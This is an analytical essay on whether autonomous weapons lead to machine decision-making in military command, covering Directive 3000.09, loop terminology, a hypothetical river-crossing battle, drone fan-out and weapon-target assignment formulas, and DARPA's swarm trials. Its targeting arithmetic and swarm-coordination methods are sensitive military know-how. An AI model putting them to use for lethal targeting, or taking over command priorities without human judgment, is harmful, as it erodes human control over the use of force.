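# Does autonomy in weapons lead step by step to autonomy in military command?

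## What separates a weapon's decisions from a commander's?

Military autonomy is the transfer to machines of decisions that soldiers and commanders have traditionally made. Those decisions vary in scale. A drone that picks one truck out of a column decides about a single strike, while software that works out where a division should attack, which units it should use and what losses to expect decides for thousands of people. Israel's Harpy drone could already find its own targets, radar transmitters, in the early 1990s, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 essay in the law and policy journal Just Security. Software for headquarters is now arriving too. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would field AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military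 Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV.

Officials and commentators use the same few phrases for delegating decisions to a drone and for delegating them in a headquarters. This makes it harder to tell whether delegation to weapons leads to delegation in command.

### What the weapon decides

Most writers start from the definition in Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The department issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in 2023, and the White House ordered a further update in mid-2026. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets ..." Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that this text drops "human" from the 2012 edition's "human operator" but still defines an operator as a person, so the meaning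 is the same. Weapon-level autonomy is a weapon's ability, once activated, to select and strike targets without further human action.

Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The weapon itself can still find and track potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has picked, time its shot and steer itself to impact. A target group must be a particular one, such as one formation of enemy tanks, rather than every tank of a given model.

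Another set of terms describes the person's role. A human in the loop must approve each action, while a human on the loop watches and can stop it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a briefing for members of the US Congress, pairs "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with human-supervised autonomous weapons, which choose and strike targets by themselves, though an operator can call off the engagement. "Out of the loop" means full autonomy. The terms are useful but imprecise, and Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) cautions that they are not universally agreed legal categories.

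US policy does not require a human in the loop either. Horowitz (2025) complained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders keep citing a requirement that does not exist. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not specify the level. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in 2026 that the department always keeps a human in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, because the official was describing practice, which can change without a change in policy.

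The same hardware can also fall into different categories depending on how an army uses it. Just Security cites the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission unaided. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. What weapons can do therefore doesn't reliably show what armed forces have delegated to them.

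### What the commander decides

Command is the authority to decide what a force will do, and responsibility for the result. Control is the narrower task of making sure units carry out the decision. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction from Australian doctrine, which breaks command into responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership. Software could conceivably take over the decision-making, but it is much harder to see how it could be accountable for anything. Command-level autonomy therefore means only that software decides a force's objectives, priorities, allocation of units and acceptable risk. If a commander approves whatever the software proposes, the software is making the decisions, even though the commander is still accountable for them.

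Delegation inside armies is much older than computers. Many Western forces say they follow mission command, which goes back to the Prussian army. The commander states an intent (the purpose, method and end state of the operation) and leaves subordinates to work out the details. This gives a captain a good deal of autonomy, but nobody sees it as a step toward the captain running the division. Hepworth and colleagues want people to treat capable machines similarly, so that humans move from controlling robots to commanding them. On their account, giving machines more autonomy would leave command in human hands. This is a proposal illustrated with an imagined operation, and it doesn't show whether armies would stop there. When they compare the principles of mission command with the abilities of machines, their own answer on several points is "Yes and No".

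Military writers also sort decisions by level of war. Tactical decisions concern fights between units. Operational decisions concern which battles to fight in a campaign, in what order, and how to supply them. At the strategic level, governments and their most senior officers decide what the war is for and what they will commit to it.

A great deal of staff work lies between the weapon and the commander, and much of the new software is for that work. Battle management matches sensors, units and weapons to targets during a fight. A decision-support system is software that analyzes, ranks or recommends while a human formally decides. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems back to the 1970s, when they relied on elaborate decision trees. Current ones parse raw intelligence and assemble it into a picture of the battlefield. They can then generate and rank courses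 of action, which are the candidate plans a staff puts before a commander.

The word "formally" matters in that definition because decision support can gradually become command-level autonomy without any change to the organization chart. Wood and colleagues list automation bias, the human tendency to go along with a machine's suggestions, among their objections. An officer with forty seconds and no other source of information probably won't reject the top-ranked plan, as an officer with an hour, a map and a second opinion could. The recommendation then becomes the decision, though nobody ordered the change.

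The language of loops is already used for more than individual weapons. In April 2026, the US military revised its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how its forces decide what to fire at. According to NDTV, the new edition describes humans as initiating actions today and looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." Such systems would place humans on the loop in a process that involves whole staffs. This describes future targeting, though, and the Pentagon's position at the time was that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

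### An attack on a river crossing

An invented case helps to distinguish the levels of decision. An enemy force has pushed across a river and gets its supplies over a single road bridge. The division facing it has strike drones and rocket artillery. An enemy radar on a hill behind the bridge guides missiles against the division's aircraft and larger drones. Supply trucks queue on the far ramp of the bridge, and the road behind them leads to a depot in a neighboring country that has so far stayed out of the war.

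| Decision | Level of war | Information needed | Usual authority | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike this vehicle | Tactical | Whether it is a military truck, and who else is near it | Drone operator, within the rules of engagement | Seconds |
| Send this drone to that vehicle | Tactical | Position, battery and warhead of each drone; which trucks already have a drone on the way | Officer directing the drones | Seconds to minutes |
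| Hit the bridge before the radar | Tactical, with effects on the campaign | Traffic on the bridge, reach of the radar, ammunition left, losses the division can bear | Brigade or division commander | Minutes to hours |
| Attack the crossing at all | Operational | Enemy reserves, other crossings, later plans for the bridge, civilians who depend on it | Commander of the campaign | Hours to days |
| Widen the war by striking the depot | Strategic | Intentions of other governments, alliances, public consent | Political leaders | Days to weeks, sometimes far less |

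The times are rough, and real armies differ over who may decide what.

For a strike on one vehicle, the drone's own camera can supply much of the information the decision requires. Under the directive, the drone is semi-autonomous if an operator picks out the six trucks now on the ramp for it to attack. If the order is to hit any military truck near the river, the drone selects the targets itself and is an autonomous weapon. Just Security describes a case that is harder to classify. A brigade sends a swarm, a group of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate among themselves under one order, against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and the directive does not make clear whether the swarm may hunt them one by one. Similarly, if the six trucks drove off the ramp into a village, the drone could use the same search routine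 to follow them, but doing so would mean accepting a risk to civilians that nobody weighed when the operator chose the target.

Deciding which drone to send to which vehicle is battle management. Each assignment also determines which vehicles will get through, so a program that only matches drones to vehicles can end up setting priorities for the fight, even though the matching looks like bookkeeping, which computers do well.

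Choosing whether to strike the bridge or the radar first is a different kind of problem, because even a perfect image of both targets would not settle it. Destroying the bridge first strands the enemy troops on the near side, but the radar survives and the next wave of aircraft flies into its missiles. Destroying the radar first makes later strikes safer but gives the trucks perhaps another hour to cross. The choice depends on what the division is trying to achieve and how many aircraft and crews it is willing to lose. These are the priorities and acceptable risks that define command-level autonomy. A semi-autonomous weapon may also rank targets, but only within a set that an operator has already selected.

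The choice to attack the crossing can be wrong even if everyone below makes each decision perfectly, because the army may need that bridge for its own advance next week. The choice is also hard to check afterwards, since nobody can observe how the campaign would have gone if the division had stayed where it was. By contrast, an observer can see whether a truck burned, and a year of fighting yields thousands of such results from which software can learn. Simulations and wargames may fill part of that gap, but skill at hitting trucks gives little reason by itself to expect skill at choosing battles. The most important consideration in the depot decision is how other governments would respond, which sensors over the river cannot detect.

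An army does not have to automate this ladder from the bottom up. A general could plan an attack on a paper map and launch missiles that choose which trucks to hit, or software could propose the whole operation while human pilots steer every drone. Having a human in the loop for one decision doesn't show whether humans make the others. People and software can even divide the decisions within a single strike. On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Outlook India, citing a *New York Times* investigation, reported that operators had directed the drone to the station while software on board chose the exact target, probably the propane tanks. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators inferred this from the wreckage, so it is likely but not certain.

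### Three claims inside one question

The question "Does autonomy in weapons lead to autonomy in command?" combines the claims that autonomy in weapons comes first, that it causes autonomy in command, and that both rely on the same machinery. Evidence for any one of these claims can easily be mistaken for evidence for the others.

The claim that autonomy reaches weapons before command is about dates, but the dates depend on what counts as autonomy. Decision-support systems from the 1970s are older than the Harpy loitering munition, but a program that ranks plans isn't making the decision as long as a human still chooses among them.

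A stronger claim is that autonomy in weapons causes autonomy in command. Suppose the division at the river acquires four hundred drones that find trucks on their own. Reports arrive faster than the staff can read them, so the staff lets software assign the drones and, before long, choose between the bridge and the radar as well. This is causation only if the division would not have handed over those choices without the drones. The order of events cannot show that, because recognizing a truck may be easier than planning an attack, and engineers tend to solve easier problems first. Autonomy in weapons could even cause autonomy in command that arrives before it, since an army that expects thousands of drones next year may buy the software to direct them now.

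Another claim, shared machinery, is that the same institutions and software support both kinds of autonomy. If one contractor sold the division a network that feeds the radar's position to both the planning program and the drones, the two kinds of autonomy could grow together without either causing the other. One could also cause the other without shared machinery, if the overloaded staff got its planning software from a different office and a different company.

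Three views differ on how autonomy in weapons relates to autonomy in command. The step-by-step view is that autonomy in weapons causes autonomy to spread upward to command. The separate-track view is that command-level AI develops from its own software, doctrine and procurement, whether or not weapons become autonomous. The joined-systems view is that networks linking sensors, planning software and weapons make command and weapons a single system.

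On the separate-track view, weapons may have come first, but that does not explain what happens in headquarters. Wood and colleagues treat decision support and autonomous weapons as different families with different problems. This fits the separate-track view, but even a sensible classification is not evidence about causes. The joined-systems view gets sympathetic treatment in Just Security, which raises the prospect of weapons as parts of a larger "mesh" of connected platforms. Lawyers and officials already disagree over whether a whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result, should count as a weapon.

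The views differ most clearly on what a ban would do. Suppose the army at the river bans drones that choose which trucks to attack. If the step-by-step view is right, the staff will have fewer machine decisions to keep up with and less reason to hand over its own. If the separate-track view is right, the army will adopt planning software as soon as it would have without the ban. If the levels have already merged, the army will struggle to say what it has banned, because the program that ranks the bridge above the radar may also pick the truck.

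## Why might autonomy in weapons spread upward to command?

The step-by-step view depends on a chain of claims. Armies field weapons that choose their own targets. Those weapons make fighting too fast, too large or too hard to observe for people to direct it as they did before. Armies then hand that direction to software, although they could instead field fewer drones, train more operators or accept a slower fight. The same thing happens at each higher level of command until software sets priorities and acceptable losses as well as choosing targets. If any of these claims fails, autonomy stops at the level it has reached.

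Most of the writers associated with this view defend only part of the chain.

### Singularity, hyperwar and the slippery slope

The idea of a battlefield "singularity" comes from Chinese military writers. Chen Hanghui, of an army command college in Nanjing, published an influential version on March 18, 2016. He expected combat to speed up until the human brain could no longer cope and had to "give up most of the decision-making power to highly intelligent machines." Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, a study of Chinese-language sources, adds that humans in Chen's scenario remain planners, administrators and commanders, with final authority but no part in each combat decision. Machines would therefore make the greater number of decisions, but not necessarily those most important to a general.

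Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, gives the fullest step-by-step account. *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his book *Four Battlegrounds*, starts with drone swarms as a tactic for particular situations. If they succeed, swarming could reorganize fighting at the operational level, with thousands of separate units spreading across a battlefield and converging to attack. Humans would set the swarm's goals and supervise it, while delegating more combat authority "little by little." Scharre puts battlefield-wide swarming decades away, "if at all," and calls the step from small swarms a major leap. In an October 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, he compared the future commander to a coach on the sidelines, who can change the team's instructions but can't intervene in the play.

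Scharre worries most about a war that governments cannot keep from escalating or bring to an end. He calls it a "flash war," after the flash crashes that trading algorithms have caused on stock markets. This danger is different from autonomy in command. Two armies' drones could start shooting at each other across a border and draw in more drones before anyone reacted, even if neither headquarters had any planning software. The commanders would have lost control of events without delegating any decisions about objectives.

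John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, founder of the AI company SparkCognition, proposed a related idea in 2017, which they called "hyperwar." The American Security Project, a think tank, quotes their definition of it as a conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop. The loop (observe, orient, decide, act) is the American fighter pilot John Boyd's model of how a combatant takes in a situation and responds. C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine waged future of conflict* (2017) described the vignettes in their original article, in which swarms fight on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. In a later book extract, Husain and Allen describe humans providing "broad, high-level inputs" while machines plan, execute and adapt. Planning is staff work, so on their account delegation goes beyond the weapon.

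Husain (2021), in *AI is Shaping the Future of War*, sketches how a planning machine might work. The program divides the battlefield into a grid, identifies the forces in each square and calculates which side has the advantage there within a given time. It then searches for the plan that inflicts the most damage with the smallest force and the fewest losses, and improves by playing against itself millions of times. Husain is probably right that no human could keep up with thousands of changing squares. But in his example a person has already chosen what the program should aim for. A division at a river crossing might instead want to keep the bridge intact, or accept heavy losses to hold the near bank.

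The grid doesn't require drones that pick their own targets, since human crews could carry out the plan. Husain expects AI to enter perception, decision and action together, so hyperwar fits the separate-track and joined-systems views about as well as the step-by-step view. His company has worked on AI for air combat, so he has a commercial interest in persuading readers that the change is inevitable.

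*Slippery Slope* (Slijper, 2019), a report on the arms industry by the Dutch peace organization PAX, describes a gradually shrinking human role in decisions about the use of force. Slijper wrote to 50 arms producers and rated 30 of them "high concern," 16 "medium concern" and four "best practice." Only 11 companies responded. Failing to give a meaningful answer counted against a company, so the ratings reflect openness as well as engineering.

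Slijper's slope ends with a weapon that selects and attacks targets without meaningful human control, far below the level of a headquarters. One of his examples, however, suggests a link to command. In an experiment called Have Raider, Lockheed Martin used an F-16 as a stand-in for an uncrewed aircraft, and a program manager said the team had begun to "marry autonomous vehicle control with autonomous battle management." This shows that one company combined the two, but not that autonomy in the aircraft created the need for autonomy in battle management.

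### When jamming cuts the link

A remotely piloted drone depends on a radio link, which an enemy can jam. If the drone cannot then continue alone, it becomes useless. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, concedes that lost communications are the strongest operational case for removing the human. The group adds that nobody can recall a weapon that is out of contact, so the risk of an unintended attack is greatest in the same situations where autonomy is most useful.

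Jamming explains well why weapons become autonomous, but it gives armies little reason to automate their headquarters. When a link is jammed, decisions shift to whatever is at the far end, and a planning program at headquarters can't direct a jammed drone any better than a general can. Under mission command, people who lose contact can already carry on from the commander's intent. Heins (2018), in *Letting Go of the Loop*, a US Air Force major's student paper at the Naval War College, would extend this approach to machines, as Hepworth and colleagues would. The commander would still decide the mission's purpose and humans would set the initial parameters, but the system would then run at least parts of the mission "off the loop," where people can no longer intervene.

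Drones can still end up making some of the commander's choices, though. Suppose the division sends thirty drones against the crossing, loses contact with all of them because of jamming, and only ten get through. Ten are enough to attack either the trucks or the radar, but not both. Unless the commander ranked the targets before launch, the onboard software has to choose between them. Jamming can therefore leave software to make decisions that the order didn't cover. This is a modest form of command-level autonomy, and better orders would prevent much of it.

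### How many drones one person can supervise

Large numbers put a different kind of pressure on human control. Fan-out is the number of vehicles one operator can supervise at once, and computer scientists have a simple way to estimate it. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work usefully before it needs attention. Interaction time is how long the operator then spends on it. The formula is:

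fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

While one drone works unattended, the operator can deal with as many others as fit into its neglect time. The "plus one" is the drone the operator has just left. Suppose each drone at the river needs 15 seconds of attention at a time. If the operator can leave each one for 60 seconds, there is time for four others, and fan-out is 5. With ten minutes, there is time for forty others, and fan-out is 41.

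The division in the example had four hundred drones. At 15 seconds of attention per visit, the formula gives these staffing needs:

| Time a drone can work unattended | Fan-out | Operators for 400 drones | Share of time an operator watches each drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 5 | 80 | 20% |
| 2 minutes | 9 | 45 | 11% |
| 10 minutes | 41 | 10 | 2.4% |

With five drones, an operator can look at each truck, check that it is military and call off the strike if a bus pulls up beside it. With 41, a drone may find a truck, judge what is nearby and strike the truck before the operator checks on that drone again. The operator still sets the search area and the types of target, and can order the drones home. But the operator no longer chooses individual targets, and probably no longer decides which drone goes to which truck, because that requires comparing many drones at once.

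A rule that a person must approve every strike limits fan-out, the number of drones one operator can handle, even if the drones fly well on their own. If each drone finds a possible target every two minutes and approval takes 15 seconds, one operator can handle at most nine drones. To reach 41, the army would have to cut approval to three seconds or drop it. Olsen and Wood note in *Fan-out* that shortening each interaction raises the number, as does lengthening the time a robot can be left alone. An army under pressure could therefore keep the formal requirement for human approval while giving the operator only enough time to press a button.

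Autonomy in weapons does not spread to command automatically. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, observed that more autonomous robots give their operators free time, and that the trend was to use it to manage more robots. An army could instead use that time to check targets more carefully. The number of operators it decides to train therefore determines how much human judgment each strike gets.

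The formula is also optimistic because it treats the drones as independent and leaves out the time an operator loses in switching between them. An operator who returns to a drone after ten minutes has to work out where it is and what it has been doing. If the drones depend on one another, as they do in a swarm, the operator must also coordinate them or leave that work to software.

Higher decisions can stay as they were whether the division has eighty operators or ten. People still choose between the bridge and the radar, and decide whether to attack the crossing or the depot at all. A commander with fewer people to manage might even have more time for these decisions.

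Scharre offers the best argument that numbers matter at higher levels of command. Armies group their forces in threes, fours and fives, and then group the groups, because a person cannot directly manage a hundred subordinates. A force of 1,024 soldiers in groups of four needs 341 leaders on five levels. Software that coordinated all 1,024 elements directly wouldn't need those levels, and Scharre thinks they might get in its way. However, the leaders in the middle also make decisions of their own. A company commander, for example, decides which platoon takes the dangerous road. If the army abolishes that post, another person or a program has to make that decision.

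This is a plausible way for autonomy to rise from weapons into the lower levels of command. But it need not rise further, and decisions could also move to a human higher up. Kania describes a Chinese practice called "skip-echelon command," in which senior officers use information technology to bypass the middle of the hierarchy and direct small units themselves, taking over decisions that mid-level officers would have made.

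### Machine speed and the pressure to copy

Officers need time to collect reports, compare options, brief the commander and write orders, and fast-moving drones may scatter and regroup several times before they finish. Scharre told Rodriguez that air defenses have had automatic modes since at least the 1980s because people cannot react quickly enough to some missiles. He imagines this narrow area of machine control growing until it covers a whole front. Software would then have to assign weapons and identify new targets continuously to keep up.

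Heins writes that some control stations for remotely piloted aircraft had as many as nine screens, more than their operators could effectively monitor. A commander responsible for a whole operation may receive information from hundreds or thousands of such sources. Heins would have AI condense it and perhaps make the "straightforward decisions" automatically. Sending the nearest drone to a truck may be straightforward, but choosing between the bridge and the radar is not. In his example, however, people were flying the aircraft, and the sensors alone overloaded them with information. A staff can therefore need software long before its weapons choose their own targets.

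Rivalry between armies could make delegation hard to refuse. Bob Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, asked how the United States would respond to competitors whose machines made bad decisions but made them faster. Heins answered that if an enemy automated killing, the United States would have "no choice" but to do something similar or risk losing the engagement. That claim is too strong, because armies could respond in other ways. Scharre expects faster and more precise attacks to make camouflage, deception and decoys more valuable, and an army can use these without matching the enemy's delegation. He also told Rodriguez that armies can choose how to use the technology, and that battlefield results will settle which methods spread.

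The answer to Work's question also depends on the level at which a decision is made. Attacking the wrong truck wastes a drone, and an army with many fast, cheap drones can absorb many such losses. But choosing the wrong battle can waste a division, so extra speed would have to bring a far larger advantage to make up for the mistakes. A rival's success with hasty targeting is therefore a poor reason to copy that haste in campaign planning.

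Husain's evidence for competitive pressure is mainly about cheap hardware. He contrasts the Turkish TB2 drone, which costs about $2 million and can stay in the air for 24 hours, with American attack helicopters that cost $100 million or more and can stay up for about two and a half hours. People fly the TB2 remotely, so its spread shows that armies copy each other's use of inexpensive drones, but not that they copy the delegation of decisions to machines. Small countries may also face this pressure, since the U.S. Naval Institute's *AI Will Change the Balance of Power* suggests that autonomous weapons will make the number of soldiers less critical. But a small country could buy such weapons without changing its general staff.

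### Which kind of slope?

Slippery-slope arguments have a bad reputation because people often describe the first step and the final outcome without explaining how one leads to the other. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the American legal scholar Eugene Volokh tried to supply that explanation. He treated a slippery slope as a causal claim that one decision makes a later one more likely, even though supporters of the first may oppose the second. Several of his mechanisms could lead from autonomy in weapons to autonomy in command, and each would leave different evidence.

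One reason is cost. In Volokh's example, a city that has already paid for police cameras can add facial recognition for much less than it would cost to build the whole system from nothing. Similarly, an army that buys autonomous drones also pays for data links, computers and technicians that planning software can use. The drones may also make it more expensive to go without such software, because the army would need larger staffs to keep up with them. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that programs gain constituencies and forces come to depend on the systems, which makes them hard to give up later.

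Budget requests that justify planning software by the number of drones it must direct would be better evidence of a cost slope than an army buying drones one year and the software the next, which would not prove one. Researchers could also compare similar brigades with and without autonomous drones to see whether those with drones adopted planning software sooner. Have Raider is consistent with a cost slope, but a single demonstration is little evidence of what an army would have bought otherwise.

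Autonomy could also spread by precedent, with permission for one use becoming an argument for permitting another. An official who has let a drone choose a truck as a target may struggle to explain why software may not choose a bridge. Precedent is strongest in courts, where judges are supposed to treat similar cases alike. Armies have no such general duty, and these two cases are not very similar. Directive 3000.09 governs weapons, so approval under it does not authorize a program to set a division's priorities. Evidence that precedent matters would be a legal review, doctrine manual or approval memo that cites an autonomous weapon as a reason to permit planning software.

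Heins comes close to recommending a deliberate slippery slope. He would start with defensive weapons because they are more "politically palatable," and use them to develop technology for offensive ones. But his proposal covers only weapons. An advocate of the step-by-step view would need to find officials using the same strategy to move from autonomy in weapons to autonomy in command.

Attitudes can also change without formal permission. Volokh argued that people often take the existence of a law as a sign that it is right. Officers who see drones hit the correct trucks every day might likewise come to regard machine decisions as normal, and then accept machine plans with less scrutiny. To test this, researchers would have to question the same officers before and after they worked with autonomous weapons, or record how often they overruled a planning program. A survey that found only high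 trust in AI would not be enough, because the trust could have another cause.

The Chinese case shows how easily autonomy could reach command. Kania found that AlphaGo's defeat of the Go champion Lee Sedol in the spring of 2016 deeply influenced the Chinese military's thinking about AI. The armed forces held high-level seminars on what the match meant for command decisions, and influential strategists took it as proof that AI could take on an important role in decision-making in war. Autonomous weapons did not cause this change of attitude toward command.

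The American case also fits poorly with the idea that using autonomous weapons makes officers more willing to accept autonomy in command. Scharre told Rodriguez that senior US officers still strongly believe in keeping humans in the loop, some four decades after automatic air defenses arrived. He added that forces have rarely used the automatic modes in combat, so most officers have had little experience that could change their minds. Wider use of autonomous drones would test the idea better.

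The slope driven by cost has the clearest mechanism of these, because a staff with more drones than it can supervise has a practical problem whatever its officers believe. It leads most directly to autonomy in battle management, where the number of drones causes the problem, and much less directly to autonomy in choosing a campaign.

### Fast fights and slow objectives

The main objection to the step-by-step view is that faster engagements need not require faster decisions about objectives. A warship's defenses may have seconds to stop a missile, but somebody decided days earlier to send the ship into those waters. Much of war also stays slow when the shooting speeds up, since trucks still need hours to bring ammunition forward and reserve divisions arrive no sooner. Even the boldest forecasts allow for human goals, since Chen keeps humans as commanders and Husain and Allen have them supply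 the high-level inputs.

The best reply is that commanders revise their objectives as a battle unfolds, and a faster battle gives them fewer opportunities to do so. Suppose the division's commander and staff need an hour to reconsider whether the bridge or the radar matters more. They could do this up to 72 times in a three-day battle, but only once if drones settle the battle in ninety minutes. The rest of the time, the division either fights with outdated priorities or lets software revise them.

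The commander can write conditional orders in advance, such as "attack the radar first if it switches on, and stop after losing forty drones." These leave the decision with a human, but nobody can foresee every case, and a hurried staff may write vaguer ones. An order to stop the crossing "with acceptable losses" leaves the program to decide how many losses are acceptable. The program is then making one of the decisions that define command-level autonomy, even though the commander chose the objective.

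This reply works for priorities within a fight. It is much weaker for the decision to attack the crossing at all, which depends on enemy reserves and later plans for the bridge, since these seldom change within minutes. It is weaker still for the decision about the depot across the border, where finding out what other governments intend is the slow part. Political and military leaders do sometimes face such serious decisions with almost no time. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had to judge a computer warning that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles, and he correctly treated it as a false alarm. The pressure on him came from the speed of nuclear missiles and did not depend on autonomy in weapons.

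## How much command do swarms take over?

Some military decisions fall between choosing a truck to hit and choosing a battle to fight, such as which drones go where, in what order, and how many the force can accept losing. Swarm software can make some of these decisions, so the step-by-step view is strongest here. Bajak (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, that experts expected faster data processing and communication between machines to push people into supervisory roles, especially if armies used lethal weapons in swarms. A supervisor could still decide a great deal by setting the swarm's objective, the importance of each target and a limit on losses, or could do little more than watch.

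### From one order to many tasks

Suppose the division at the river orders a swarm to stop supplies from crossing. No single drone can carry out that order, so a person or a program has to split it into tasks, such as watching the road, destroying the radar and hitting the bridge. Each task needs drones with the right cameras or warheads and enough battery to get there. The plan has to change whenever the enemy shoots a drone down.

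A central program can match drones to tasks if every drone reports its position and condition. But the reports use up radio capacity, and the swarm loses its coordinator if the enemy jams or destroys the computer running the program. The drones can instead bid for tasks among themselves. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026), a paper partly from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, describes one way to do this. Each drone calculates how much it would add to the whole attack by taking a particular target, and bids that amount. Neighboring drones compare bids and pass on the best ones until the network agrees. The losers bid again, allowing for the targets that already have a drone. Bids for different targets don't affect each other, so the swarm can accept several at once. That saves radio messages, which an enemy could use to locate the drones.

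Mammadov and colleagues used simulations to test their method, in which all the drones share a list of targets with a value for each. No drone needs information about what weapons the others carry, or even how many others there are. The researchers take the target values as given.

### Three drones, a bridge and a radar

Researchers call this matching the weapon-target assignment problem. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) frames it as a search for the assignment that does the greatest expected damage. For drones that can each attack once, the formula is:

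expected value = Σⱼ vⱼ × [1 − Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ]

Here vⱼ is the value of target j, and pᵢⱼ is the chance that drone i destroys it. The term xᵢⱼ is 1 if drone i attacks target j and 0 otherwise, and no drone may attack more than one target. Π multiplies the chances that each attacking drone fails, which gives the chance that the target survives. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that the attack destroys the target, and Σ adds the results for all the targets. The formula assumes that the drones succeed or fail independently.

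Suppose the division has three drones left, each with a 0.5 chance of destroying its target. Two drones sent at the same target have a 0.75 chance of destroying it, and three have a 0.875 chance. The bridge is worth 10 points. The table shows the expected value of each plan for two values of the radar.

| Drones on the bridge | Drones on the radar | Radar worth 6 | Radar worth 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
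| 3 | 0 | 8.75 | 8.75 |
| 2 | 1 | **10.5** | 13.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 9.5 | **14** |
| 0 | 3 | 5.25 | 10.5 |

If the radar is worth 6 points, the best plan sends two drones to the bridge and one to the radar, which scores 10 × 0.75 + 6 × 0.5 = 10.5. If the radar is worth 12, the best plan sends one drone to the bridge and two to the radar, which scores 10 × 0.5 + 12 × 0.75 = 14. Bidding gives the same answers. When the radar is worth 6, the first drone takes the bridge, where it adds 5 points. The second takes the radar, because it adds 3 points there and 2.5 at the bridge. The third takes the bridge, because it adds 2.5 points there and 1.5 at the radar.

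Both columns use the same drones, odds and arithmetic. The command decision was to value the radar at 12 rather than 6, and a person or a program can run the calculation without making such a decision. Software is also better suited to the calculation because the number of possible assignments grows so quickly. Three drones can be divided between two targets in only eight ways, but twenty different drones can be divided among ten targets in 100 billion billion ways. An army can leave the search for the best assignment to software and still set its own priorities.

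In practice the separation is less clear. Suppose the enemy shoots down the drone heading for the radar, which is worth 6 points. The two remaining drones are both heading for the bridge, and that plan has an expected value of 7.5. Sending one to each target would raise the expected value to 8, so the program redirects a drone to the radar, cutting the chance of destroying the bridge from 75% to 50%. A commander who needs the bridge destroyed tonight would strongly object. The program calculated correctly, but it was maximizing average points, and the commander cared about one target. An engineer who knew nothing about this operation may have chosen what the program maximizes.

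Limits on losses can also be numbers. Mammadov and colleagues subtract points for each weapon used, so choosing the size of that penalty means deciding what losses are acceptable. In the original example, the third drone adds 2.5 points, so the program will hold it back if the division sets the penalty at 2.6. If the penalty is above 5, the program will not attack at all, because even the first drone adds only 5.

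Software could set the target values as well. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) proposes using a large language model to direct the assignment of interceptors to targets. Its formula scores each pairing with a weighted combination of how the interceptor and target are moving and the parameters of the mission. That seems reasonable for missile defense, where a threat's urgency depends heavily on its speed and distance. But measurements of movement can't show whether a bridge matters more than a radar. A program that ranked such targets itself would be exercising command-level autonomy, even if it controlled only three drones.

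### One commander and a hundred robots

The most detailed evidence on human supervision of large swarms comes from OFFSET, a program of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*, DARPA foresaw small infantry units using swarms of 250 or more aircraft. The program held six field exercises in mock towns at US Army training sites. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the last one, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021, in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*. Their team, led by the defense contractor Raytheon BBN, brought up to 139 drones and 44 ground robots and added up to 100 simulated vehicles. On the main days of data collection, one person usually directed 80 or 90 physical vehicles and at least 30 simulated ones.

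That person, the swarm commander, sat in a building with no view of the robots and wore a virtual reality headset that showed a model of the town. People had written the mission plan beforehand. Typically, the robots would first survey the buildings, then use the results to find a high-value target and secure it. The commander started each phase and could add orders, such as surveying a particular building. If the commander did not specify which vehicles to use, a central program called the dispatcher chose nearby ones with the right equipment. The robots planned their own routes, and when a drone's battery ran low, another could replace it.

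Adams and colleagues recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and voice to measure the strain on them. Their algorithm classed the commander as overloaded in 3.2% of 12,181 estimates. At one estimate every five seconds, that is about half an hour of overload in seventeen hours. The researchers concluded that one person can supervise such a swarm.

This is good evidence that one person can command a swarm, but weaker evidence that an ordinary soldier could. There were only two commanders, and both had helped develop the system and used its headset for hours every week. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload with a model from an earlier study, even though much of the job was visual. The count of one person also leaves out much of the crew, who changed batteries, acted as safety spotters and looked after the vehicles. Adams told reporters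 that she was not presenting the work as "a final solution," though she was talking about delivery drones.

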